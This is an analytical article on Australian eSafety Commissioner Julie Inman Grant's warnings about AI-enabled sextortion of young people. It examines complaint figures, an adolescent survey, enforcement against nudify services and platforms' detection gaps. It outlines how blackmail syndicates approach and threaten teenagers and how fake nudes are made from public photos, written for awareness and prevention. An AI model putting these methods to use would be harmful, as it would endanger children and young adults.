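# Julie Inman Grant's warnings on AI-enabled sextortion of young people

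## Sextortion and the first AI warnings, 2018 to 2024

Sextortion is blackmail in which someone threatens to share an intimate image of a person unless that person meets a demand. Julie Inman Grant is Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the head of the national online safety regulator. Since 2023 she has warned that generative AI (software that produces text, images or speech on request) could give blackmailers new ways to deceive young people and new images to threaten them with. By 2023, sextortion already accounted for more than half of the complaints her office, eSafety, received about intimate images.

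In financial sextortion, the blackmailer wants money or something of monetary value, such as gift cards. Inman Grant wrote in "Lifting the veil on sextortion", an August 2024 post for eSafety, that this kind tends to target young men and is commonly run by criminal enterprises overseas. Other blackmailers want more nude images, or sex, and tend to target young women and girls. The Australian Institute of Criminology (AIC) found a similar split in *New research highlights nature of sexual extortion experiences among Australian adolescents*. Male victims more often faced demands for money from someone they had never met in person, while female victims more often faced demands for intimate material. The AIC also found that all genders were equally likely to experience sextortion, although males heavily outnumber females in complaint figures.

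Inman Grant took office in January 2017 after two decades in policy and safety roles at Microsoft, Twitter and Adobe, according to her profile in The Policymaker. Her powers come mainly from the Online Safety Act 2021, under which eSafety runs four complaint schemes, for cyberbullying of children, serious online abuse of adults, illegal or restricted content, and image-based abuse. The image-based abuse scheme covers intimate images that someone has shared, or threatened to share, without consent. The Commissioner can require an online service to remove such an image, according to the *ACMA eSafety annual report 2023–24* (2024) from eSafety and ACMA, the communications regulator that supplies her staff. She can also give the person responsible a formal warning or an infringement notice, or ask a court for a penalty.

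Other powers apply to companies' systems as a whole. Under rules called the Basic Online Safety Expectations, she can compel a company to report how it protects its users, and she can also enforce industry codes and standards on illegal and restricted content. All four complaint schemes cover synthetic as well as real material, eSafety (2024) told a Senate inquiry, so someone depicted in a fabricated nude can ask for its removal.

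Much of eSafety's everyday work is asking platforms to act against accounts. According to *Insights from eSafety's image-based abuse reporting and removal scheme*, eSafety made 9,520 reports to platforms about users' behaviour between August 2018 and June 2023, and 80% of them led to the removal of the account. Over the same period it sent 1,961 requests to take down material, about 90% of which were at least partly successful, but neither kind of action leads to the arrest of blackmailers in other countries.

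### How a financial scheme works

A typical case starts with a friend or follow request from a stranger, often with pictures of an attractive young woman. Inman Grant described syndicates first "bombing" a high school, sporting team or youth group with requests, so that the profile seems to share many friends with a particular boy by the time he looks at it. In early 2023, victims most often said they were first contacted on Instagram or Snapchat. The Daily Aus' *Men made 86% of sextortion reports to eSafety in 2025* describes complaints from that year in which contact began on Tinder, Grindr or Instagram and later moved to WhatsApp or Telegram.

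The Australian Federal Police (AFP) listed that move from one app to another among the warning signs for parents in *Promising results as sextortion reports drop but concern for children remains* (2024). Other signs include a conversation that suddenly turns sexual and a sexual image sent right away with a request for one in return. Inman Grant said in eSafety's *Sexual extortion and child abuse reports almost triple* (2023) that blackmailers send fake explicit content to win trust. If the target suggests a video call to check who they are talking to, the stranger may claim that the webcam or microphone is broken. The stranger may also promise to delete whatever the target sends.

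Once the blackmailer has an image, or has recorded the target undressed on a call, they threaten to send it to family, friends and colleagues, using the target's own contact list to make the threat specific. AFP (2023) quoted the acting Assistant Commissioner Hilda Sirec, who said that syndicates were "targeting a victim's entire friend list". The blackmailer sends a stream of aggressive messages demanding immediate payment, often of more than a young person can afford. Inman Grant said in eSafety's *Young men bear the brunt of sexual extortion as reports rise* that victims had told eSafety of paying more than $10,000. Paying brings further demands. She advises victims to pay nothing, take screenshots, report the account and then block it, after which, she wrote, the contact eventually stops. Above all, she urged victims to tell someone, because some young victims had taken their own lives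 rather than seek help.

Nearly all of the blackmailer's effort in this sequence goes into getting one image, and a fabricated nude makes most of that effort unnecessary. The blackmailer copies an ordinary photo from a public profile and runs it through a nudify service, an app or website that uses AI to turn photos of people into fake nudes. The first message can then be the threat, which can work as long as the target fears that other people will believe the image. Advice about being careful with strangers does not help much, because the target may never have replied to one, let alone sent a picture.

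Altered photos were recognised as blackmail material before the current AI tools existed. *Sexual extortion trends and challenges*, a position statement that eSafety first published in August 2020 and has since revised, lists them alongside hacked files and images left over from a past relationship. eSafety added that some blackmailers have no image and are bluffing. AI reduced the skill and time needed to make a convincing fake. By 2024 Inman Grant was telling senators that thousands of nudify apps were online, many of them free and usable by anyone with a smartphone. Survey evidence on how often blackmailers use manipulated images came later.

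### Complaint figures

eSafety received 432 reports of sextortion in 2018/19 and 6,187 in 2022/23. It put the increase at 1,332.2%, and the arithmetic is right: the difference is 5,755 reports, or 13.32 times the starting figure. The comparison is slightly generous, though, because the data begin on 18 August 2018 and the first "year" is almost seven weeks short. Scaled to twelve months, 432 becomes roughly 500, and the 2022/23 figure is about twelve times as large instead of fourteen.

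Inman Grant gave a more important caveat in a footnote to her 2024 post, where she said eSafety had expected reports to grow as people became aware of the image-based abuse scheme. A new complaints service receives few reports at first, whatever the level of crime, so the totals alone don't show how much of the growth came from more blackmail and how much from greater awareness.

There are reasons to think that awareness of the scheme was only part of it. Greater awareness should have lifted every kind of complaint, yet sextortion's share of all image-based abuse reports rose from about 51% in 2018/19 to 68% in 2022/23. Much of the growth also came late. In 2021/22 some 55% of just over 4,000 reports concerned sextortion, which makes about 2,200, so the number nearly tripled in the following year. The quarterly figures show the same jump, from almost 600 in the first quarter of 2022 to more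 than 1,700 a year later, 90% of them from males. Police saw a surge at around that time too, with a rise of nearly 60% in reports of children being blackmailed in December 2022. (They had sent schools an urgent warning early that month, which may itself have prompted some young people to come forward.)

Sextortion reports to ACMA and eSafety then fell by a third, to 4,142 in 2023/24. Their annual report gives 6,152 for 2022/23 and eSafety's research gives 6,187, a difference too small to affect the trend. Sextortion still made up 57% of the 7,270 image-based abuse reports in 2023/24, and 91% among males aged 18 to 39. eSafety's *Swipe right for sextortion* gives a total of a little over 3,300 for the calendar year 2025.

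The sextortion total understates how many children are affected. When the target is under 18, the authorities treat the case as child sexual exploitation, and eSafety tells victims to report it to the Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation (ACCCE), which the AFP leads. eSafety's image-based abuse scheme still receives some reports of child sexual exploitation, but it counts them in a separate category, which grew from 61 reports in 2018/19 to 1,407 in 2022/23. The undercount is greatest among schoolboys, since more than 90% of the victims in reports to police around the end of 2022 were male.

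The ACCCE received an average of 300 sextortion reports a month in 2023. In the first half of 2024 it received 560, or 93 a month. The AFP attributed the fall to public awareness and account closures. Working with banks and AUSTRAC, the government's financial intelligence agency, it had shut down more than 1,800 Australian bank, financial services and digital currency accounts linked to offshore groups that were extorting teenagers. The AFP also said police intelligence showed criminals complaining to one another about how hard it was to get money out of young Australians.

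A fall in reports can also mean that fewer victims are reporting, and the AFP still called the crime under-reported. The Nightly's *DO NOT PAY* reported that police suspected blackmailers were threatening more than 1,000 Australian children a month, several times the number of reports in even the worst year. Still, eSafety and the ACCCE deal largely with different age groups, and both recorded a steep drop at about the same time. That makes a real decline in 2024 more plausible than either count would alone.

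By contrast, another ACCCE series, which is easy to mistake for a sextortion count, rose. *41 per cent jump in online child sexual exploitation reports* (2025) gives a total of 82,764 reports for 2024/25, up from 58,503 the year before. The total covers every form of online child sexual exploitation, and most of the reports come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearing house in the United States. It therefore does not show whether sextortion of Australian children rose or fell that year.

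### The AI warnings of 2023 and 2024

Inman Grant was linking AI with sextortion by April 2023, while reports were still climbing. That month she and her staff drafted an opinion article on AI regulation for the Australian Financial Review, and eSafety (2026) later released the draft under freedom of information law. She focused on the persuasive power of conversational AI, writing that such tools "could soon open the door" to more persuasive forms of child grooming, sexual extortion and impersonation. She raised deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or voice recordings made or altered with AI, as a separate problem and did not mention blackmail with a fabricated nude.

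She was similarly careful when she announced the first-quarter figures for 2023. She called on companies to stop criminals from using generative AI against children and said the new technologies had the "potential" to cause harms that were harder to detect. The scam, as she described it at the time, did not involve AI.

In May she went further, writing on Twitter that generative AI's manipulative power for grooming and sextortion "is no longer speculative", Fox News reported. As evidence, she said eSafety was already receiving reports of cyberbullying and image-based abuse involving deepfakes. Those reports showed that people were using AI to abuse others. Image-based abuse can include blackmail, but she did not say that any of these cases did, so the evidence was weaker than her claim. Guardian Australia's *AI tools could be used by predators to 'automate child grooming'* carried a more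 tentative version of the same concern, that someone might build chatbots to contact young people.

In August 2023 eSafety published a position statement on generative AI. It recommended measures based on Safety by Design, the office's principle that companies should build protections into a product before harm occurs. In the announcement, *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI*, Inman Grant said the office had that month received its first reports of students using AI to make sexually explicit images of other students. She added that people had already reported child sexual abuse material made with AI, and that complaints about deepfake pornography were still few but increasing.

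The student cases were a different offence from financial sextortion. Inman Grant described them as bullying, and her account doesn't suggest that anyone asked for money. In The New Daily's *AI is the latest weapon in the arsenal of school bullies*, internet researcher Tama Leaver advised families to always notify the school, which is sensible when the culprit is a classmate but of little use against an overseas syndicate.

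By mid-2024 Parliament was considering a bill to criminalise deepfake sexual material. In her *Senate Standing Committee Opening Statement* on the bill, Inman Grant said that voice cloning and manipulative chatbots "could supercharge" grooming, sextortion and other sexual exploitation of young people. She again listed deepfake child sexual abuse material, deepfake pornography and cyberbullying as harms that were already occurring. She told the senators that women and girls were the subjects of 99% of pornographic deepfakes online, while sextortion particularly affected young men and boys. The figures she cited on the growth of deepfake pornography therefore cannot measure AI-enabled financial sextortion, because the people in the images are mostly not the people whom the syndicates blackmail.

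Her fullest statement in these two years was "Lifting the veil on sextortion". The post is undated, but she mentions a police conference taking place "this week", and Queensland Police Service's *Youth, Technology and Virtual Communities Conference 2024* (2024) gives the conference dates as 19 to 21 August. She wrote that criminals are often early adopters of technology, and that those overseas "could be" using nudify apps to start their attacks and face-swapping software to hide who they are on video calls. One of her biggest concerns was that manipulative chatbots "will start being deployed" against young people, with more precision and on a far larger scale. She gave no cases or figures for any of these uses.

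The three techniques would also serve different purposes. A nudify app creates a fake image, so the victim need not send one. Face-swapping and chatbots help trick the victim into sending a real image, so they would make the older scheme work better. Face-swapping would defeat the most obvious check a suspicious teenager can make, asking the stranger to turn on a camera.

The post opens with the rise from 432 reports to 6,187, which Inman Grant called an "ongoing increase". That series ended in June 2023, and she did not attribute any of the growth to AI. The next year's count, which ACMA and eSafety published that October, was a third lower, even though nudify apps were spreading. Blackmailers could still have taken up AI while the total fell for other reasons. But in September 2024 the AFP still described offenders as tricking or coercing a person into sending sexual images, and it still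 listed a broken webcam as a warning sign.

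## Fabricated nude images: survey evidence and advisories, 2025 to 2026

Inman Grant gave no figures when she warned in 2024 that blackmailers could be using nudify apps. In a survey published in February 2025, about two in five teenage victims of sextortion said the blackmailer had used digitally manipulated material, a term that covers more than AI fabrication. The advisories and enforcement that followed dealt mostly with a different offence, pupils making fake nudes of other pupils.

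### The survey of adolescents

The Australian Institute of Criminology ran the survey with eSafety in mid-2024. In *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*, Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 1,953 people aged 16 to 18, all members of online panels who complete questionnaires for incentives. The researchers set quotas by age, sex and place of residence, but later dropped respondents first contacted through a parent, which left young women (55.6%) and 18-year-olds (44.4%) slightly overrepresented. The researchers asked respondents whether anyone had ever threatened to share an intimate image unless they met a demand, such as for money or photos.

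Of the full sample, 220 people (11.3%) said yes, and 57.7% of them had first experienced it before turning 16. About half of the 220 (50.5%) had faced a demand for money, a gift card or something else of financial value, and 43.6% had faced a demand for more intimate material. Most refused, and only 20 sent anything of financial value, 13 of them $50 worth or less. By contrast, some victims had told eSafety they paid more than $10,000.

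Of the 220 teenage victims, 41.4% (about 91 people, or 4.7% of everyone surveyed) reported digitally manipulated material, and another 6.8% were unsure. If the 220 were a random sample of teenage victims, the margin of error would be about 6.5 percentage points either way, for a range of roughly 35% to 48%. But they were drawn from people who join survey panels, which adds error that cannot be calculated.

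Wolbers and colleagues were "cautious" about generalising to the wider community or other ages, though they thought the overall prevalence was probably similar among 16- to 18-year-olds across Australia. The 11.3% prevalence they found is well above the 3.5% to 5% in earlier surveys of young people. They attributed the difference to different definitions, samples or recruitment, or possibly a real increase. They recorded answers for each person, not each incident. Since about a third of the victims had experienced sextortion more than once, two answers from the same teenager may describe different blackmailers.

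The 41.4% does not measure how often blackmailers used AI, because a face pasted onto someone else's body in an ordinary photo editor would count as manipulated, and so would a real nude that the blackmailer had altered. For 70.9% of victims, the most recent incident was also more than a year before the survey, and so before mid-2023. Only about 60 had experienced sextortion in the past year. Even if all 60 had faced manipulated material, at least 27 of the 91 victims who faced such material must have had their last experience before mid-2023 (allowing for four people who gave no date). eSafety received its first reports of students making AI nudes of classmates in August 2023. Some of the earlier cases may also have involved AI, but older editing methods probably explain many of them.

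Wolbers and colleagues did not break down the use of manipulated material by type of demand, but their totals for young men give a range for how many reported both manipulated material and a financial demand. Of the 82 young men who had experienced sextortion, about 31 reported manipulated material and 65 reported a financial demand. Those numbers add up to 96, so at least 14 of the 82 must have reported both, and at most 31 did, which is between 1.7% and 3.8% of all the young men surveyed. For those with more than one experience, the manipulated material and the financial demand may have come from different people.

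The gender comparison gives little support to the idea that fakes are mainly a tool of financial sextortion. Young men were far more likely than young women to face financial demands (79.3% against 33.6%), but manipulated material was no more common among them (37.8% against 43.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant). If the syndicates that blackmail boys for money were the main users of fabricated images, such images should be more common among young men.

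Whether the victim had met the blackmailer in person made more difference. Among victims who had not, 47.2% reported manipulated material, compared with 32.0% of the rest. They were also more likely to be threatened within a day of first contact (57.0% compared with 25.3%). This fits a blackmailer who makes an image from a public photo instead of first building a relationship with the victim, although a practised scammer can also get a real image within hours. In about 24 of the 91 cases involving manipulated material, the victim had met the blackmailer in person, so a sizeable minority of these cases did not involve anonymous groups overseas.

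Of the adolescents who said they had never shared intimate material with anyone, 6.1% had experienced sextortion, compared with 25.1% of those who had shared some. Based on these percentages, roughly 85 of the 220 victims had never knowingly sent an image. Some may have faced a fake, and others a secret recording or a bluff, but the published results do not distinguish between these. Advice against sending nudes, though sensible, would therefore not have protected many victims. Wolbers and colleagues recommended that platforms set young users' privacy to the maximum by default, partly so that strangers could not reach their photos. Sextortion was more common among respondents with public accounts (15.2%) than among those with private ones (10.4%), although people with public accounts may differ in other ways.

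### The Press Club speech

The AIC published the survey with comments from Inman Grant, who discussed fake accounts, stolen profile photos and reused scripts but did not mention manipulated images. She also said sextortion reports to eSafety had risen by more than 1,300% since 2018.

Four months later, on 24 June 2025, Inman Grant gave what appears to be the same figure for a different period. In *Swimming between the digital flags* (Inman Grant, 2025), her speech to the National Press Club in Canberra, she said that sextortion was "reaching crisis proportions" and that teenagers and young adults were making 1,300% more reports of it than three years earlier. The figure almost certainly comes from eSafety's count for 2018/19 to 2022/23, which rose by 1,332.2%. That count covered all ages over nearly five years and ended two years before the speech. eSafety attributed 60% of the sextortion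 reports in it to people aged 18 to 24.

A fourteenfold rise in three years is inconsistent with the number of sextortion reports. There were about 2,200 in 2021/22, so a fourteenfold rise would have meant around 31,000 a year, but eSafety received a little over 3,300 in all of 2025. The press still repeated the three-year period. *Australia’s eSafety commissioner takes fight against harmful online behaviour* (Rintoul, 2025), a report for The Nightly, is one example.

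The second statistic in the speech was a 60% rise over 18 months in reports of child sextortion targeting 13- to 15-year-olds. Inman Grant attributed the figure to her investigators and said reports from boys of 16 and 17 had also increased. She gave no counts and did not say which earlier period she was using for comparison. The 18 months presumably began around January 2024, and in the first half of that year sextortion reports to the ACCCE ran at less than a third of their 2023 average. Both the rise and the fall could be real, since the ACCCE covers all under-18s and eSafety sees only some of the cases. A 60% rise from a small base may also amount to a few dozen reports.

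Neither number was about AI. She discussed nudify apps separately, saying that hardly a week passed without a deepfake crisis in some Australian school and that the apps were harming teenagers, "mostly girls". She did not claim that AI had driven a fourteenfold rise in blackmail, but someone who heard only the highlights could easily have drawn that conclusion.

### The June 2025 advisory and the reports behind it

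In the same week, eSafety issued an advisory on nudify apps and a guide for schools on handling deepfake incidents. Inman Grant also wrote to education ministers, urging them to make sure schools reported suspected crimes to the police. In the announcement, eSafety said reports from under-18s about digitally altered intimate images had "more than doubled" in the past 18 months, compared with the total for the seven years before. Four out of five reports involved female targets.

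The wording leaves the size of the increase unclear. It could mean that the 18 months produced more than twice as many reports as the previous seven years combined, which would be a more than ninefold rise in the monthly rate. It could also mean that they doubled the running total, which would be a nearly fivefold rise. The seven-year period is also hard to explain, because eSafety's published research on the scheme begins in August 2018, less than five and a half years before the 18 months started.

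The announcement gave no absolute numbers, but briefing papers that eSafety's staff prepared for a Senate hearing in February 2026 do. According to eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026), the image-based abuse scheme received 55 reports involving digitally altered intimate images in roughly the second half of 2025, up from 25 in the same period a year earlier. The 55 reports came from people of all ages and made up 1.4% of the 3,843 reports to the scheme in that period. Sextortion was the largest category.

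The 1.4% figure is hard to reconcile with the survey's 41.4%. If two in five of the sextortion reports in those months had involved manipulated material, eSafety should have counted several hundred such cases. Part of the gap must come from the different populations, since the survey covered adolescents' experiences over their whole lives and most people who report sextortion to eSafety are adults. Some may come from how staff classify reports. The briefing does not explain whether a sextortion complaint that mentions a fake image also counts as an altered-image report. If it doesn't, the 55 would leave out sextortion complaints involving fake images. Under-reporting is also likely, and Inman Grant said school leaders had told her office that deepfake incidents were becoming more frequent. Still, the complaints to eSafety do not show that fabricated nudes had become a common means of blackmail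 by the end of 2025.

eSafety's advisory, *Deepfake damage in schools*, is mainly about pupils. It advises parents to talk to their children early about deepfakes and to stay calm if their child is involved, whether as target, bystander or creator. It says parents should keep screenshots, links and usernames but never save the explicit image, and should report the incident to the school, the police or eSafety. It advises schools to have a response plan and to put the wellbeing of the people affected first.

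The advisory covers extortion only briefly. eSafety wrote that nudify apps can turn ordinary photos into "tools of humiliation, coercion, or blackmail", and that the threat of a deepfake can be enough to manipulate someone even when no fake exists. The advisory has no guidance on responding to a demand for money and omits eSafety's central advice to sextortion victims, which is not to pay. In the accompanying announcement, Inman Grant said her office had seen the apps used to "sexually extort children in the school yard and beyond". She did not say how many cases there were or whether the extortion was for money, more images or something else.

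### School photos and the British blackmail case

eSafety's advisory of July 2026 was about the photos that schools publish. In the announcement, eSafety's *School photo posts vulnerable to emerging AI threat*, Inman Grant said the office had received more than 100 reports between January and March about anonymous accounts targeting schools and their staff. The accounts posted AI-generated dance videos, face swaps, memes and invented stories about teachers, mostly on TikTok and Instagram. Almost all of the reports involved pictures taken from schools' own websites or social media. In the advisory eSafety noted that the people behind such accounts were often thought to be current or former students, and much of what they posted was not sexual at all.

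eSafety advised schools to decide what a photo adds before posting it, to check that consent is current, and to leave out names, uniforms and locations that identify a child. A school can crop a picture, take it from further away or share it in a closed group, and it should review old posts too. eSafety acknowledged that posting fewer photos reduces the risk but cannot remove it, because other public sources of images may remain.

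This time eSafety included blackmail by outsiders in its case for caution. It cited overseas media reports that criminals had taken student photos from school websites and made sexually explicit images for "a school extortion attempt". It did not name a country or mention any Australian case, but the description matches an incident in Britain. UK Safer Internet Centre's *Schools given advice on image safety to keep ahead of threat* (2026) describes how blackmailers took pictures from a secondary school's website, altered them with AI and sent the results to the school with a demand for money. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery, confirmed that about 150 of the images were illegal and made a digital fingerprint of each, which technology companies can use to block copies.

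The British case is better evidence of AI-enabled blackmail for money than anything eSafety had published by then. Police were involved, specialists examined the images, and the blackmailers needed only photos of the children that were already public. But they targeted the school, not an individual teenager. A school has more money than a 15-year-old, has a duty to protect many children at once, and is more likely to call the police. The UK Safer Internet Centre said in May 2026 that such incidents did not yet appear to be widespread, though the experts it works with thought it "only a matter of time" before criminals targeted more schools. Two months later, the Internet Watch Foundation's *New guidance for parents and carers* (2026) still cited one school as its example of this kind of blackmail, although it also described a broader increase in offenders sexualising openly available photos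 of children.

### Enforcement against nudify services

On 2 September 2025 eSafety issued a formal warning to a UK-based company that ran two of the world's most visited nudify websites, which together drew about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. It found that the company lacked adequate safeguards against the creation of child sexual exploitation material, in breach of one of Australia's mandatory industry standards. The sites advertised the ability to undress "any girl" and offered a "schoolgirl" option. eSafety said it was concerned about Australian school children using the sites to make fake nudes of their peers.

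Cyber Daily's *UK-based ‘nudify’ app maker blocks Australian access* (2025) reported that the company blocked Australians from three services that November. Inman Grant expected a "tangible impact" on the number of school children who fell victim. But the services later returned under a new owner, with age checks. In May 2026, eSafety (2026) ordered another operator, in Argentina, to keep children off its service, and noted that Australian traffic to it had risen sharply over the previous six months. That period began at about the time the UK company withdrew, so some of its users may have moved to the other service. eSafety did not make that connection, and interest in such services may have been growing anyway.

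The Argentine operator had ignored eSafety's earlier approaches, but after the order its service and two associated ones closed to Australians until they could introduce age checks. eSafety's June 2026 announcement, *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*, put the total at seven services that had withdrawn or taken steps to comply. The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026) put it at eight by October.

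A blocked page or an age check may be enough to stop a 14-year-old who wants to humiliate a classmate, because much of this abuse is impulsive. The services blocked visitors from Australia, but an overseas blackmailer could still upload an Australian boy's photo, and an adult criminal can pass the age checks.

In their January 2026 briefing, eSafety's staff described another gap in the law. The standard used against the UK company covered only child sexual exploitation material, and the age-restriction codes control who can see explicit images but don't stop anyone from generating them. Neither addressed the systematic production of fake nudes of adults, even though men aged 18 to 24 are among the most frequent targets of financial sextortion. eSafety could still order the removal of a particular image, but that is little help while the blackmailer is only threatening to post it. The law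 passed in November 2026 added a power to block nudify services outright.

A filter that refused photos of minors would do more against syndicates, because it could stop a user in any country. eSafety had faulted the UK company for lacking such safeguards, but it specified only the age checks when it described the relaunched services. Such images also come from tools other than dedicated nudify services. In January 2026, eSafety opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after reports that people may have used it to create child sexual exploitation material.

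eSafety also approached Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models for others to download. The company changed its terms so that everyone who uploads a model must take steps to prevent its use for child sexual exploitation material. Unlike the blocks on Australian visitors, this rule applies to account holders everywhere, so it could in principle make new tools harder for an overseas group to find. It cannot recall the models that people already have. As ICMEC Australia's *Understanding nudify apps* (2025) explains, openly available models underlie most nudify apps, and once someone has downloaded one, it is entirely under that person's control. A syndicate with its own copy could go on making fake nudes if every commercial nudify service closed.

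## What eSafety asked of platforms and what they did, 2024 to July 2026

Blackmailers who make fake nudes still need an online platform to reach their targets. On 22 July 2024, Inman Grant gave transparency notices to Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp. The notices required the recipients to report every six months for two years on child sexual exploitation and on sextortion of both children and adults.

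eSafety said in February 2026 that companies that do not respond risk penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. That penalty does not apply if a company answers fully but protects its users badly, but eSafety can publish a finding that the company falls short of the Basic Online Safety Expectations, or check whether it has breached the separate industry standards.

The companies' answers are also self-reported. According to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, X (formerly Twitter) left parts of an earlier notice blank in 2023 and later corrected an answer about livestreamed abuse, blaming an "inadvertent error". In *A baseline for online safety transparency* (2025), the first report in the new series, eSafety acknowledged that it had not tested every response. According to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*, Inman Grant argued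 in November 2026 that company assurances are not enough and that regulators need the power to examine systems themselves.

### The five steps

In June 2026 eSafety listed five steps it expects platforms to take against sextortion. The first is language analysis, in which software scores messages for similarity to known extortion scripts and flags those with high scores for review. This suits financial sextortion because syndicates reuse their wording. Threats that victims passed on to eSafety include "I OWN YOUR VIDEO" and "ONLY MONEY CAN HELP YOU NOW". Platforms could use the software to intervene when the stranger asks for a nude or when the threats begin. Intervening at the request is much better for the victim because the blackmailer has no image yet.

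The second step is to run classifiers (software that sorts accounts or messages into categories) on signals other than the text of messages. A sender may share no friends with the people they contact, write from an unusual region, or have been blocked by other users before. These signals are most useful at first contact, when a syndicate is sending requests to a whole school. They also work on encrypted services, because the company does not have to read messages.

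The third step, reporting, usually happens after the threats have started. On an encrypted service, user reports are also the main way for the company to see what someone wrote. When a WhatsApp user reports an account, the app sends the company the last five messages from that account. The fourth step is enforcement. Microsoft told eSafety that on Xbox it bans the blackmailer's device as well as the account. This helps future targets more than the current one, because the blackmailer has already saved the current target's image.

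The last step is for companies to share information, because blackmailers often contact a victim on one app and threaten them on another. Through an industry programme called Lantern, companies exchange usernames, email addresses and keywords linked to abuse, so a ban on the first app could alert the second. In 2024 Facebook and Instagram passed details of accounts banned for child exploitation to WhatsApp, which has the same owner, but WhatsApp did not send back details of its own bans at scale, citing legal and technical restrictions.

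Companies also share databases of image fingerprints, known as hashes, from images already confirmed as abusive, so that platforms can check each upload for a match. These databases don't include a photo that a boy has just taken, or a nude that a blackmailer has just made from his profile picture. Snap told eSafety that photos taken in its app are new and so unlikely to match. Once someone adds an image's hash, platforms can block later copies, but by then the blackmailer has usually made the threat.

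Matching could still catch the nude picture that a blackmailer sends as bait. In July 2026 Inman Grant told eSafety's readers that her investigators kept seeing the same scripts and images across multiple scams. Her office had already given several companies examples of the fake pictures that blackmailers commonly use.

Language analysis does not depend on whether the victim's image is real, because the threat is worded much the same either way. But when a blackmailer with a fabricated nude opens with the threat, the software has no earlier messages to analyse, and the victim may see the threat before anyone can act.

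### Three reports

The August 2025 report covered the second half of 2024. Apple, Skype, Microsoft Teams and Google's Chat, Meet and Messages used no language analysis to detect sextortion. Snap used it on private messages only after someone reported them. eSafety credited Discord with an improvement for scanning direct messages to some teenagers, after having no such tools in 2023. Discord's answers in the same report show that this was a limited trial that ran from April to July 2024, so it had ended a year before eSafety praised it.

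The office also wrote in that report's glossary that deepfakes were "increasingly being used" for sextortion, whether or not the victim had ever sent an image. It gave no figure for the increase. Elsewhere it repeated the 41.4% figure from the survey of adolescents, but a single measurement cannot show a trend.

In February 2026, eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2* found some improvement at every company in the first half of 2025. Snap had cut its median time for handling user reports of child exploitation material from 90 minutes to 11. Meta was using more lists of extortion terms, including one from Thorn, an American child safety organisation, and Google had begun taking in signals from Lantern, but Discord had not brought back its language tool. In eSafety's announcement, Inman Grant said her office had given several of the companies common scripts and language indicators, and that it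 "beggars belief" that they had not used them.

The third report, published on 14 July 2026, focused on sextortion and covered the second half of 2025. Skype had closed in May 2025, leaving seven companies, whose final answers were due in August 2026. The Next Web's *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech’s response to child sexual abuse* (2026) noted in July that the fourth and last report was still to come, and eSafety does not appear to have published it by early December.

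### What each company was doing by the end of 2025

eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3* reported gaps at all seven companies, above all in language analysis. The table shows where each company used language analysis to look for sextortion.

| Company | Used language analysis on | Did not use it on |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Nothing | iMessage |
| Discord | Nothing | Any part of the service |
| Google | YouTube | Chat, Meet, Messages |
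| Meta | Facebook, Instagram and Threads; public channels; reported messages | Other messages on Messenger and Instagram Direct |
| Microsoft | Xbox | Teams |
| Snap | Reported material | Chats that nobody had reported |
| WhatsApp | Channels; reported messages | Other private messages |

**Apple** relied on Communication Safety, a feature that detects nudity in images and videos on the user's own device and blurs it. It was on by default for children whose accounts gave their correct age, and adults could turn on a similar feature. Users could report someone inside iMessage only through the warning that came with a blurred image, so a user who received a written threat but no image could not report it there. This could happen if the blackmailer had obtained the image on another service, was bluffing, or described a fabricated nude without sending it. Even with an image, the victim might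 have to send Apple their own nude to complain. iMessage was among the top three services named by children who told eSafety where they had received threats.

**Meta** scanned public material on Instagram and Facebook by default, but in private messages it analysed only what users reported. It had begun to change this by introducing classifiers built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to look for adults grooming Australian minors in Instagram's private messages without waiting for a report. It had recently begun to extend these classifiers to sextortion. In March 2026 Meta announced that Instagram would remove end-to-end encryption from private messages that May, and eSafety urged the company to use the change to scan more of those messages.

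**Snap** warned users aged 13 to 17 when a message came from certain risky senders, such as someone with no mutual friends or someone other users had reported. Australian teenagers clicked to block or report the sender in 0.30% of cases and clicked through to the message in 99.64%. A year earlier, the figures were 0.61% and 98.94%. eSafety presents these as shares of teenagers, but Snap explained in the first report that its percentages were based on the number of times teenagers saw the warning.

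The figures suggest that the warning stopped very few conversations when it appeared. They don't show how teenagers respond to blackmailers in particular, because many of the senders may have been harmless, and someone who opens a message can still block the sender later. If most warnings concern harmless strangers, teenagers have good reason to make a habit of dismissing the warnings.

**Discord** also alerted teenagers to messages from unfamiliar users and used a model to find and remove communities engaged in sextortion. eSafety objected that a lone blackmailer or a former partner might not belong to such a community. Users still could not report someone from within a voice or video call.

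Google had added a reporting form to Messages that eSafety called lengthy and complicated. During the six months, Google received no reports of child sexual exploitation through the form worldwide. Microsoft relied on Teams users to report sextortion, although it had a working tool on Xbox.

**WhatsApp** had a reporting button but no category for sextortion or child abuse. It had told eSafety for the first report that a single button makes reporting easier, especially for people who do not read well. It used software to decide which reports its staff should see first. eSafety was concerned that the last five messages may give reviewers too little context. In a financial scheme, though, those messages may well contain the threat.

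Two of the most important services, TikTok and Telegram, did not have to answer these questions every six months, though both had received separate notices before. Among children who told eSafety where a blackmailer first contacted them, TikTok was the most common service for first contact and Telegram was the most common for threats.

### Is the technology "readily available"?

Inman Grant said in July 2026 that companies had failed to respond adequately "despite the technology being readily available". Renju Jose reported for Reuters that Google, Meta, Snap, Microsoft and Apple did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Their side comes mostly from answers they had already given eSafety.

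Those answers partly support her. In 2024 Microsoft ran language analysis on every text area of Xbox by default, and a human moderator checked each account it flagged. Google and Meta also had tools for public material. These companies could build or buy the software, but it is less clear whether they could use it well in private conversations.

End-to-end encryption, which iMessage, WhatsApp and Messenger use, is the strongest reason why some of them did not. Only the sender and recipient can read an encrypted message, so the platform cannot scan it in transit. Encryption does not explain the gap on Teams, which is not end-to-end encrypted by default, on Discord's text messages, or on Instagram Direct, where encryption was optional. For Chat, Google instead cited privacy and legal concerns about scanning private communications, and added that a stranger needs a user's email address or phone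 number to make contact. That requirement offers little protection when a blackmailer has already persuaded the target to share one of these on another app.

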